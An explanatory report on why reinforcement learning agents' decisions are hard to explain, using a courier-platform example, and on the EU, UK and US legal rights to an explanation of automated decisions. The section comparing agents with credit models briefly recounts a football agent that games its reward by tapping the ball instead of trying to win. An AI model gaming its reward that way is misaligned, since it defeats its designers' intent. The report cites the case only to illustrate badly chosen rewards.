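# Explaining the decisions of reinforcement learning agents under a right to explanation

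## Reinforcement learning agents and what it means to explain them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The system, called an agent, observes a situation, acts, receives a number that rates the result, and then faces the situation that follows from its action. After many rounds, it favours the actions that lead to the highest total rating over time. Engineers have used the method to build programs that play Go, robots that handle objects and systems that manage traffic. It also suits a business that must make decisions about the same people week after week, such as a platform that assigns work.

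Explaining an agent means giving someone an account of why it acted as it did. Developers need such accounts to find faults. European law and some law elsewhere also give people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that seriously affect them. Whether anyone can honour that right depends a good deal on how agents work, particularly on where the reason for an action lies.

### A courier and two weeks of work

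Suppose a delivery platform uses an agent to plan two weeks for a courier who recently received two complaints. The numbers in this example are small enough to check by hand.

The *state* is the information on which the agent bases its next action, here the courier's count of recent complaints. The agent cannot distinguish between two couriers with two complaints each, even if one was rude to customers and the other kept collecting orders from a slow restaurant. In the overview *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) calls this problem perceptual aliasing, where one observation fits several situations that may each need a different action.

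The agent has two *actions* this week. It can offer the courier jobs or pause the courier. A *reward* is the number that follows an action. Offering jobs earns 10 and costs 2 in complaints, so the reward is 8. Pausing earns 0. Next week the consequences arrive. If the agent offered jobs, the platform loses a client with probability p, which costs 24 and leaves no income; otherwise the client stays and the week earns 10. If the agent paused the courier, next week earns 10 for certain. The risk rises with the courier's record:

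p = 0.1 + 0.2 × complaints

With two complaints, p is 0.5.

A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one run. Here, offering jobs can produce two trajectories, one with rewards of 8 and 10 (total 18) and one with rewards of 8 and −24 (total −16). Pausing produces only one, with rewards of 0 and 10 (total 10).

To compare actions, the agent needs one figure for each. The *Q-value* of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking it in a given state, and the *value function* gives the total to expect from the state itself. The equation that ties them together, which Murphy presents as one of Bellman's optimality equations, is

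Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × E[V(s′)], where V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in s′

Here s is the present state, a the action, R the immediate reward and s′ the state that follows. E stands for the average over the possible next states, each weighted by its probability. The symbol γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they come. At γ = 0 an agent is myopic and pursues only the immediate reward. Where the number of steps is fixed and known, as with two weeks, a designer can set γ to 1 and count every reward in full. Then:

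Q(offer) = 8 + 0.5 × (−24) + 0.5 × 10 = 1

Q(pause) = 0 + 10 = 10

So the agent pauses the courier, although offering jobs yields a higher reward this week (8 against 0). The designer sets the discount factor γ, and whether the courier is offered jobs this week depends on it. If γ were below about 0.47, the agent would offer jobs, since 8 − 7γ would then exceed 10γ.

A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. Running the same sums for other complaint counts gives this agent's whole policy:

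| Recent complaints | p | Q(offer) | Q(pause) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 14.6 | 10 | offer |
| 1 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 10 | pause |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | pause |
| 3 | 0.7 | −5.8 | 10 | pause |
| 4 | 0.9 | −12.6 | 10 | pause |

The agent isn't given the probabilities in that table, so it has to estimate the Q-values from experience. One common method is Q-learning. After each step, it moves the old estimate a small fraction of the way towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). Suppose the current estimate for offering jobs is 4, the fraction is a tenth, and the agent has already learned next week's values. If the client leaves, the target is 8 − 24 = −16 and the estimate drops to 2. If the client stays, the target is 18 and the estimate rises to 5.4. Over many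 couriers with two complaints, the drops and rises balance at an estimate of around 1.

An agent trained this way ends up with the figures 1 and 10. It keeps no separate record of the 0.5 or the 24, and its output contains no reference to a client. Anyone who asks why pausing scored higher has to reconstruct that information. Some agents, called model-based agents, learn to predict what the environment will do next, and a developer can at least inspect those predictions.

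Chance also makes decisions harder to explain. An agent that only repeats what has worked would never discover anything better, so many agents explore. A simple scheme takes a random action with some small probability, say 0.1, and otherwise takes the action the agent estimates to be best. If the only two actions are to pause a courier or not, this scheme pauses a courier with a spotless record one time in twenty. The true explanation for such a pause is that the system was experimenting.

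### Why nobody can simply read the policy off

A table is enough for five complaint counts. A real platform's state would include details such as location, ratings, hours and weather, and no table could list every combination, so designers approximate the value function or the policy with a neural network. Saulières gives two standard designs. The Deep Q-Network estimates Q-values, and the Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic learns a policy and a value function together.

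Such a network is a long list of numbers, called weights. It takes in the state as a row of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function. It repeats this layer by layer until it produces one number per action. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. Anyone with access can print all the weights, but no single weight contains the rule about complaints, because the rule's effect is spread over thousands or millions of weights that also serve other purposes. Examining neurons one at a time is of limited help because, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people.

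Developers, like everybody else, may not know why an agent chose an action. Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, recall the program AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that turned the game. David Silver of DeepMind, which developed AlphaGo, reportedly had no idea why the program had chosen the move until he examined its calculations.

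Work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable, shows what it takes to get further. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without any built-in model of it. They found plans for future moves in the network's internal activity, and altering those plans changed the agent's behaviour. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network of the same design by hand. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid laid over the game board. In many of them, high activity on a square means that a box reaching that square will go in a particular direction. The team classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. Erasing those channels' memory from the previous step cut the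 share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. By editing the channels for box moves, the researchers could make the agent take a different action they had chosen 86% of the time.

This is about as good as evidence of an agent's reasons gets, because the researchers changed the supposed reason and the action changed with it. But it took them a great deal of manual work on one puzzle game, and they still could not label 21 of the 96 channels.

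Since 2026, one rough shortcut has been to give an agent's weights to a large language model and ask what the agent does. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, tried this with networks of 1,218 weights that play a simple repeated game against an opponent. A mid-size open model recovered the network's full program in 62 of 66 replies. It did much worse with faults, and when given a network with one output altered, it located the problem in 5 of 18 replies and repaired it in 4.

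Language models seem to read small policy networks more reliably than large ones. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) summarises results from Liu and Yang, who found that GPT-6 Astra read networks of 353 weights reliably but got worse at 3,457. At larger scale, *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) recounts that Takehi and colleagues gave the same model the weights of four game-playing policies, and it named the right game each time. It also repaired a driving policy of 171,664 weights in one reply. But naming the game a network plays doesn't explain why it made a given move. Crayton adds that when researchers score a policy by sampled play, it is hard to tell a correct policy from a lucky one. On this evidence, a language model can now read very small policy networks, but exact reading is still not possible for anything the size of a commercial system.

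### How an agent differs from a credit score

Much of the thinking about explaining automated decisions developed around classifiers, which sort one case at a time. A credit-scoring model, for example, takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a likelihood of default. Its developers train it on past loans whose outcomes they know. As Dazeley and colleagues describe it, each case is independent of the others, so a local explanation only has to identify which inputs, or which stages of processing, produced the result.

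The payoff from an agent's action may come many steps later. The agent paused the courier because a client might otherwise have left the next week. The pause kept the client, so the platform's log will show a pause followed by an ordinary week worth 10, but not the possible departure that justified the decision. The figure of 1 for offering jobs would never appear in the log either, because offering can only produce totals of 18 or −16.

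Actions also change what the agent sees later. Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a review of 189 studies, notes that supervised learning, the kind behind a credit score, treats its cases as independent, and that reinforcement learning cannot. Each state an agent reaches depends on what it did in the one before. If it spent the past month sending this courier on long trips at rush hour, it partly caused some of the complaints. "You were paused because you had two complaints" would then be accurate but would omit the agent's earlier decisions. A refused loan can also damage an applicant's finances, but ordinary scoring models aren't trained to take that into account.

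An agent also differs from a credit model in its goal. A credit model's predictions can be checked against whether the borrower repaid, but an agent has only its rewards, and Dazeley and colleagues stress that the people it affects do not automatically know what those are. The field works on what Murphy calls the reward hypothesis, that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Designers sometimes choose that reward badly. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns extra reward for touching the ball may learn to tap it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The flaw is less obvious in the courier's case, where a pause costs the courier a week's earnings but the platform's rewards count that loss as 0. If the explanation is only that pausing scored higher, it leaves out who decided what would count towards the score.

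### An action, a trajectory or a whole policy

Explaining an agent can therefore mean several things. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers and sorted them into three groups by the target of their explanations.

An explanation can cover a single action, a trajectory or the whole policy. For a single action, such as pausing a courier this week, it might compare the two Q-values or identify the complaints as the input that decided the outcome. A courier who went from full weeks to none over two months may want an explanation of the trajectory, which shows how earlier events led to later ones. A separate reason for each of the eight decisions would not show this. An explanation of the policy describes what the agent does with couriers in general. In this example, one sentence describes it completely: the agent offers jobs to couriers with no recent complaints and pauses everyone else.

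Answers at different levels can all be true and still omit what different people need to know. The comparison of 10 with 1 explains this courier's pause but doesn't show that a single complaint would have been enough, as the table does. The one-sentence policy includes that fact but omits the reason for the rule, which is that the client might leave.

Researchers have no agreed way to classify explanations of reinforcement learning agents by scope. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) use the same two categories as research on classifiers: local explanations cover one decision, and global explanations cover the whole model. A trajectory does not clearly fit either category, because it is more than one decision and less than a policy, yet it is often what a person has experienced.

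### Post-hoc explanations, interpretable policies and fidelity

Methods also differ in whether they explain a finished model or build one that people can read. A separate method produces a *post-hoc explanation* for a finished model, which stays unchanged and still makes the decisions. An *interpretable policy* is one that people can read directly, such as a short decision tree or a list of rules, so the policy itself is the explanation. Puiutta and Veith describe the usual trade-off. Models built to be simple give accurate explanations but tend to perform worse, while post-hoc methods preserve performance but make it harder to get an explanation that is both simple and satisfying.

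A *surrogate model*, a simpler model that developers train to imitate the agent, can serve as an interpretable policy or as a post-hoc explanation. A decision tree trained this way is an interpretable policy if the platform uses it to replace its network. If the network still makes the decisions and the tree only supplies the reasons, the courier gets a post-hoc explanation, however readable the tree is. Surveys classify surrogates differently for this reason. Puiutta and Veith count them as post-hoc, while Saulières lists them under interpretable policies and counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a surrogate to an opaque one.

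Any post-hoc account may describe something other than the agent. *Fidelity* measures how closely an explanation or surrogate matches what the agent does. The simplest version is the share of cases in which the two choose the same action, but this can make a surrogate look better than it is. Suppose an agent pauses couriers who have at least one complaint, and that of 100 couriers, 80 have no complaints, 5 have one and 15 have two or more. A surrogate with the rule "pause at two complaints" agrees with the agent on 95 couriers but is wrong about all five who have exactly one complaint. If one of those five asked for an explanation, they would receive a rule under which they should not have been paused.

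A surrogate's errors do more damage when decisions come in sequence, because one wrong action leads to states the agent would never have reached, and the surrogate's later choices then follow from a different history. Crayton therefore counted a program as recovered only if it matched the network on every possible sequence of opponent moves up to ten rounds. One reply failed that test by giving a program with 36 internal states for a network that needed two, and the program matched the network only in the first two rounds.

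A rule can match every action an agent takes without showing which rewards shaped its behaviour. The rule "pause anyone with a complaint" reproduces the courier agent's every choice, so its fidelity is 100%, but it would also fit an agent whose rewards penalised complaints directly and had no term for losing clients.

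## What statutes and courts require an explanation to contain

In the European Union, the platform's duty to explain its decisions to the courier comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Under the GDPR, the courier is the *data subject*, the person whom the data describe, and the platform is the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

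### The provisions of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A controller can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them and lays down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the controller relies on a contract or on consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, but does not mention an explanation.

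Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require a controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions of the Article 22 kind and, "at least in those cases", to give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences for the person concerned. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it gets them from somewhere else, and Article 15 when the person asks. The duty in Article 15 is usually cited as Article 15(1)(h). Under Article 12(1), the information must also be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, in clear and plain language.

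The word "explanation" comes from Recital 71, which says that the safeguards around automated decisions should include a right to obtain "an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals are the numbered statements at the start of an EU law that set out its aims. Courts use them to interpret the law's articles, but recitals don't create rights by themselves.

### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

Lawyers and computer scientists disagreed for years about what right to explanation, if any, the GDPR created. Goodman and Flaxman opened the argument in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They predicted that the GDPR would in effect create such a right, and suggested that an adequate explanation would at least show how a model's inputs relate to its predictions.

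Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that the GDPR created no such right, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*. They pointed out that the European Parliament had wanted the right in a binding article, but the final text has it only in a recital. They also distinguished explaining how a system works in general ("the platform pauses couriers when their complaints make it likely that a client will leave") from explaining why it reached a particular decision ("we paused you this week because you had two complaints"). Controllers must provide the information in Articles 13 and 14 when they obtain the data, usually before any decision exists, so it can only describe the system in general. Since Article 15 repeats the same words, the three authors read it as requiring the same general description.

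In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017), Selbst and Powles argued that this reading is too narrow. They said information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it and helps that person use their other rights, including the right to contest. They also doubted that the two kinds of explanation can be separated so neatly, since somebody who knows how a system works and what data went into it can work out the decision. That is true of a system that always gives the same output for the same input, but not of an agent that explores, because a courier could know the agent's whole policy and still not know whether a particular pause was an experiment.

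Edwards and Veale raised a different objection in *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), arguing that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy people needed, whatever the text provided. Few people have the time or expertise to use an explanation, and a right that individuals must invoke can leave a faulty system running for everyone else. They put more hope in duties that controllers owe without anyone asking, such as impact assessments before a system goes live. They expected useful explanations to focus on the person's own case rather than the entire model.

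In an influential 2018 proposal, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell suggested that controllers could give *counterfactual explanations*, which state what would have had to differ for the outcome to change. For example, a controller can say "You would have received the loan if your income had been €3,000 higher" without describing how the model works internally. They did not think the GDPR required such statements, but they thought controllers could provide them without disclosing much about their software.

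### SCHUFA: when a score counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, addressed this in two cases about credit scores. The first, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21, was decided on 7 December 2023. A lender had rejected an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score, it outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision.

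The CJEU rejected that division of labour and held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the agency would not have to explain the logic because it had made no decision, and the lender, which had made the decision, could not explain the logic because it would not know it. The Court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which protects people even if they never invoke it.

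A platform's decision may therefore still fall under Article 22 if a manager approves whatever the agent recommends. The judgment leaves it to national courts to decide, as a question of fact, how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly". *SCHUFA* settled who owes an explanation but not what it must contain. In January 2024, an Austrian court with a pending case on that point told the CJEU that *SCHUFA* had not answered its questions.

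### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

That second case, C-203/22 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), is the leading authority on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. Austrian courts had already found that the agency owed CK meaningful information. It had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". Its information also showed that she had very good credit, although the phone company had refused her because her credit was not good enough.

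The court in Vienna that had to enforce the earlier ruling asked an expert what the agency should hand over. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for every factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check whether the explanation was true. The court then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

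The CJEU began with the wording, which varies between languages. The French, Dutch and Portuguese versions of "meaningful" suggest useful information, the Romanian version suggests relevance, and the Spanish and Polish versions suggest importance. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. The judgment's phrase "procedure and principles" comes from the Czech and Polish texts, which use words for procedure and principles respectively where the English has "logic".

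The Court's core reasoning is in paragraphs 55 to 66. It found that the main purpose of Article 15(1)(h) in automated decisions is to let people use their Article 22(3) rights to express a view and contest the outcome (paragraph 55). Those rights do not fully protect people who cannot understand the reasons for a decision before they challenge it (paragraph 56). Citing Recital 71, the Court concluded that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism and its result (paragraph 57). It thus used the recital to interpret a binding article, much as Selbst and Powles had proposed, and rejected the view that Article 15 covers only the system in general.

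Paragraph 58 defines the right as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to obtain a specific result. Under paragraph 59, a controller can't comply by simply handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or by describing every step in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court objected to the "mere communication" of a formula and did not forbid providing one with an explanation. Paragraph 60 refers to older guidance from European data protection authorities, under which controllers should look for simple ways to convey the rationale or criteria and do not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

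Under paragraph 61, the person has to be able to understand which of their data the system used, and the complexity of the operations does not relieve the controller of its duty. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the judgment, goes slightly further and states that people should understand which data the controller used "and how". The press release is not binding, but the addition fits paragraph 58, since an account of a procedure can hardly leave out how it used the data.

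In paragraph 62, the Court said that for profiling of the kind at issue, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court said only that a national court could accept it for a credit profile, and didn't hold that a counterfactual is always enough.

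People can check the accuracy of their data under the general right of access at the start of Article 15(1), not under point (h) (paragraph 63). CK could also obtain the profile that the agency sent to the phone company if the agency had failed to give it to her (paragraph 64). If the real profile differed from the one she received, the agency had to explain how it arrived at the real one (paragraph 65). Paragraph 66 restates the right as the answer to the Vienna court.

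Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a controller that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also found the GDPR incompatible with an Austrian provision that excluded access, as a rule, whenever access would compromise a business secret. An authority can demand all the information it needs to investigate, but CK did not win a general right to everything she would need to audit the score.

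The Court did not decide whether an approximation can describe the procedure "actually applied". This matters for reinforcement learning because a controller may know its agent only through a surrogate model or another post-hoc method. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, argues that an approximation is not enough. Post-hoc accounts are not guaranteed to be accurate, so they are a poor basis for contesting a decision, and Douglas concludes that the right is feasible only where the model is interpretable. The judgment does not ban opaque models, but it makes the controller bear the risk that an approximation is wrong. If it is wrong about the person who asked, the controller has not described what it did, and it cannot defend itself by saying that its model was too complicated.

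### A five-part test

Paragraphs 55 to 66 of the judgment contain five requirements, which the Court did not number. The right-hand column applies them to the courier with two complaints.

| Requirement | Paragraphs | In the courier's case |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The explanation names the data used | 61 | The count of recent complaints, and any other input about the courier |
| 2. It describes the real procedure | 58, 65 | The agent compared expected totals for offering jobs and pausing, and expected to lose a client |
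| 3. It is concise and intelligible | 58–60 | A few plain sentences, not the network's weights or a log of every calculation |
| 4. It allows the person to contest the decision | 55–56 | Enough to dispute a complaint, or to object that the platform ignores a courier's lost earnings |
| 5. The controller owes it however complex the system | 61 | The same duty for a five-row table and for a large neural network |

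The fifth requirement concerns the duty to explain, not the text of the explanation, but it rules out the answer controllers would most like to give. The second and third requirements are hard to meet together, because a full account of a neural network's calculation is accurate but unreadable, and a short, readable rule may be wrong. For instance, the surrogate rule "pause at two complaints" fails the second requirement when the platform gives it to a courier who was paused with only one.

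A statement of how different data would have changed the outcome is shorter, but it still has to be correct, and it is easy to get wrong. It would be false to tell the courier that one complaint fewer would have changed the outcome, because the agent also pauses couriers with one complaint. "With no recent complaints, you would have received jobs" is true. It is short, names the data, and shows the courier which facts to dispute, but it doesn't mention the client whom the agent expected to lose. *Dun & Bradstreet* does not decide whether a national court would accept it as a description of the procedure when the reason for the action was a prediction about next week.

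### Three newer rights in EU law

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only to a solely automated decision, or to a score that someone else draws strongly on. Three later laws cover decisions in which a person plays a larger part.

Article 86 of the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation that uses an AI system, which the Act calls a deployer, makes a decision based on the system's output. The system must be a high-risk one listed in Annex III, which includes systems that assess creditworthiness or allocate work according to people's behaviour. The decision need not be solely automated, but it must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the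 main elements of the decision taken", wording that Douglas compares with the GDPR's. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the right, so a person with a claim under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR has to use that instead.

It is uncertain whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026 and it entered into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The postponed duties include the duty in Article 26(11) to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them, for which Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* notes a fixed start date.

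Read literally, Article 86 has applied since August, because it is in the Act's chapter on enforcement and remedies, not in the chapter on high-risk systems that contains the postponed duties. A deployer could reasonably respond that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027 because Article 6, the rule that makes it so, is in the postponed chapter. The literal reading seems stronger, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. A claimant who won on this point might still receive little explanation, because deployers do not yet have to keep the system's logs and suppliers do not yet have to give them the instructions that would help them explain its output.

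The Consumer Credit Directive (Directive 2023/2225) is more specific. Under Article 18(8), if a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask the lender for a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask for a review of the assessment and the credit decision. These rights apply whenever the assessment involves such processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty to explain by having an employee sign off. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026.

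The law closest to the courier's case is the Platform Work Directive, Directive 2024/2831, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It protects self-employed couriers as well as employees. Article 11 gives them a right to an explanation, without undue delay, of any decision that an automated decision-making system takes or supports. The definition covers systems used for decisions that significantly affect people's work, including their access to assignments and their earnings. The platform must also name a contact person with whom the courier can discuss the facts, circumstances and reasons behind the decision.

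If the platform restricts, suspends or terminates an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. Article 10(5) also requires a human being to make such decisions. If an agent suspended a courier's account by itself, the platform would breach the directive however well it explained the suspension. A case where the agent leaves the account open but sends no jobs is harder to classify. The right to an explanation applies because the agent has affected the courier's access to work, but the platform could deny that it has restricted the account. The courier can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to give a precise and substantiated written reply.

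| Right | Trigger | What the person can obtain | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated decision with significant effects | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decision based on the output of an Annex III high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on a literal reading; arguably 2 December 2027 |
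| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessment that involves automated processing | The logic, risks and effects of the processing | 20 November 2026 |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 11 | Decision that an automated system takes or supports | An explanation and a contact person; written reasons for the most serious decisions | 2 December 2026, through national law |

The two directives bind platforms and lenders only through national legislation, so the wording a courier or borrower can rely on differs between countries. No CJEU judgment comparable to *Dun & Bradstreet* interprets any of the three newer rights. The five-part test is a reasonable guide to them because they share its vocabulary and purpose, but the words "actually applied" come from the Court's interpretation of the GDPR and do not appear in the other texts.

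### The pending reform of the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the plan, describes two changes relevant to explanations. Article 22, which now prohibits automated decisions with some exceptions, would instead permit them under certain conditions. A controller could also treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment and credit as a result.

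The other change concerns access requests. It would leave the formula in Article 15(1)(h) as it is and amend Article 12(5), which lets controllers charge for excessive requests or refuse them. According to EDRi, the proposal would let controllers refuse, delay or charge for requests they claim are abusive. Together, the changes would let controllers make more automated decisions and turn away more of the people who ask about them. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, reports a European Trade Union Institute study that found the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights at work.

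The Council, which represents the member states, has been less willing to change Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft of 21 May, returned to the subject in a milder form. One of its recitals again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. It keeps the Commission's point about contracts, that a controller is not barred from automating a decision just because a human could make it. Where several automated methods would work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive one.

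The May draft would require controllers to demonstrate that a person making an access request had an abusive intention, and repeated requests would not automatically count as excessive. But the draft's examples of abuse include a request made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". An employer might cite that phrase against a worker who seeks an explanation in order to sue, although gathering evidence is different from disrupting a trial.

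The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The published summaries focus on matters other than Articles 15 and 22. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting, and mentions no change to access requests or automated decisions. *AI* (2026), by Max Schrems's privacy group noyb, objects to the new permission to use personal data for AI. The May draft therefore indicates the Council's direction on Articles 15 and 22, but ministers may have approved different wording in October.

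None of this is law yet, so the 2016 text and the two judgments still apply. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the institutions can only start after that. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two parliamentary committees in June largely kept the safeguards on data subjects' rights and automated decisions from an earlier committee text.

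### The United Kingdom and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Controllers may now make solely automated decisions more freely, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. The controller must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. British courts may take account of *Dun & Bradstreet* but do not have to follow it, so a courier in London cannot be sure of getting an explanation of the procedure actually applied.

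The United States has no general right to an explanation, but it has had a narrow one in lending for half a century. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, whether a person or a machine made the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored", which is close to the CJEU's "actually applied". But it requires much less explanation of the procedure. The lender need not tell applicants how or why a factor counted against them, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A notice that lists "length of residence" can comply without revealing whether the applicant had moved too recently, or what would have changed the result.

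Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have gone further by requiring deployers of high-risk systems to give people the principal reasons for an adverse decision about, for example, a job, loan or housing. Deployers would also have had to disclose how and how much the system contributed to the decision, and the type and source of the data. Legislators postponed the law to 30 June 2026, then took up the subject again in the 2026 session with SB 26-189, so the 2024 wording is no longer a reliable guide to what Colorado residents can demand.

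## Which step is the decision: legal analysis of agents that act repeatedly

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from "a decision", in the singular. A platform's agent may act on the same courier hundreds of times in a month, and the article provides no way to tell which of those actions is the decision. That choice determines when the courier's rights begin and how far back an explanation has to go.

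In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the CJEU noted that the GDPR does not define "decision" and interpreted the word broadly. With a credit score, a court can look for the decision, the automation and the significant effect in one event, but with an agent, the automation may lie in one step and the effect in another, or the effect may appear only when the steps are taken together. Both of the Court's leading judgments concern credit scores, so much of the analysis below is inference from them.

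### Two regulators on agents

Data protection authorities in Spain and Britain have both written about agents. They mean language-model agents, programs in which a large language model plans a task and uses tools such as email or databases to carry it out.

The Spanish authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), distinguishes automation from automated decisions. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that finds events for employees and sends them summaries, which automates much work without making an Article 22 decision. If an agent does make such a decision, the GDPR's usual conditions, safeguards and information duties apply. The controller chooses how much freedom the agent has, from proposing actions that a human carries out to acting while a human watches. The AEPD warns that an agent whose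 reasoning drifts may end up making decisions that breach Article 22.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published a report on agents in January 2026. It expects agents to increase automated decision-making as they take over more complex tasks. According to the report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, organisations that let agents make decisions about people need to consider how the decisions affect those people and how to tell them about the automation. They also need a way for people to contest the decisions and for humans to intervene meaningfully. The report is not formal guidance, and its *Next steps* chapter describes it as early-stage thinking and mentions a statutory code still in preparation. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions in general, which the ICO (2026) put out for consultation from 31 March to 29 May,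 is more useful for determining what counts as a decision.

Neither document on agents gives a test for finding the decision in a series of actions, but their legal analysis still applies to reinforcement learning. According to the law firm blog Inside Privacy, the AEPD's view is that whether Article 22 applies depends on a decision's effects and on meaningful human intervention, not on the use of autonomous technology. The technical warnings apply less directly, because both authorities worry about language models that invent facts and store them, and an agent that reads a count of complaints from a database has no exact equivalent of this problem.

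### Small steps with a large total

Suppose a courier earns €400 a week and the agent cuts the jobs it offers by 3% every week. The first cut reduces the courier's weekly pay by €12. The twentieth reduces it by less than €7, because each cut is a percentage of a smaller sum. After twenty weeks the courier earns about €218 a week and has lost roughly €2,100 in total. A court that looked for a single step with a significant effect would never find one, and the later steps would look more harmless than the first.

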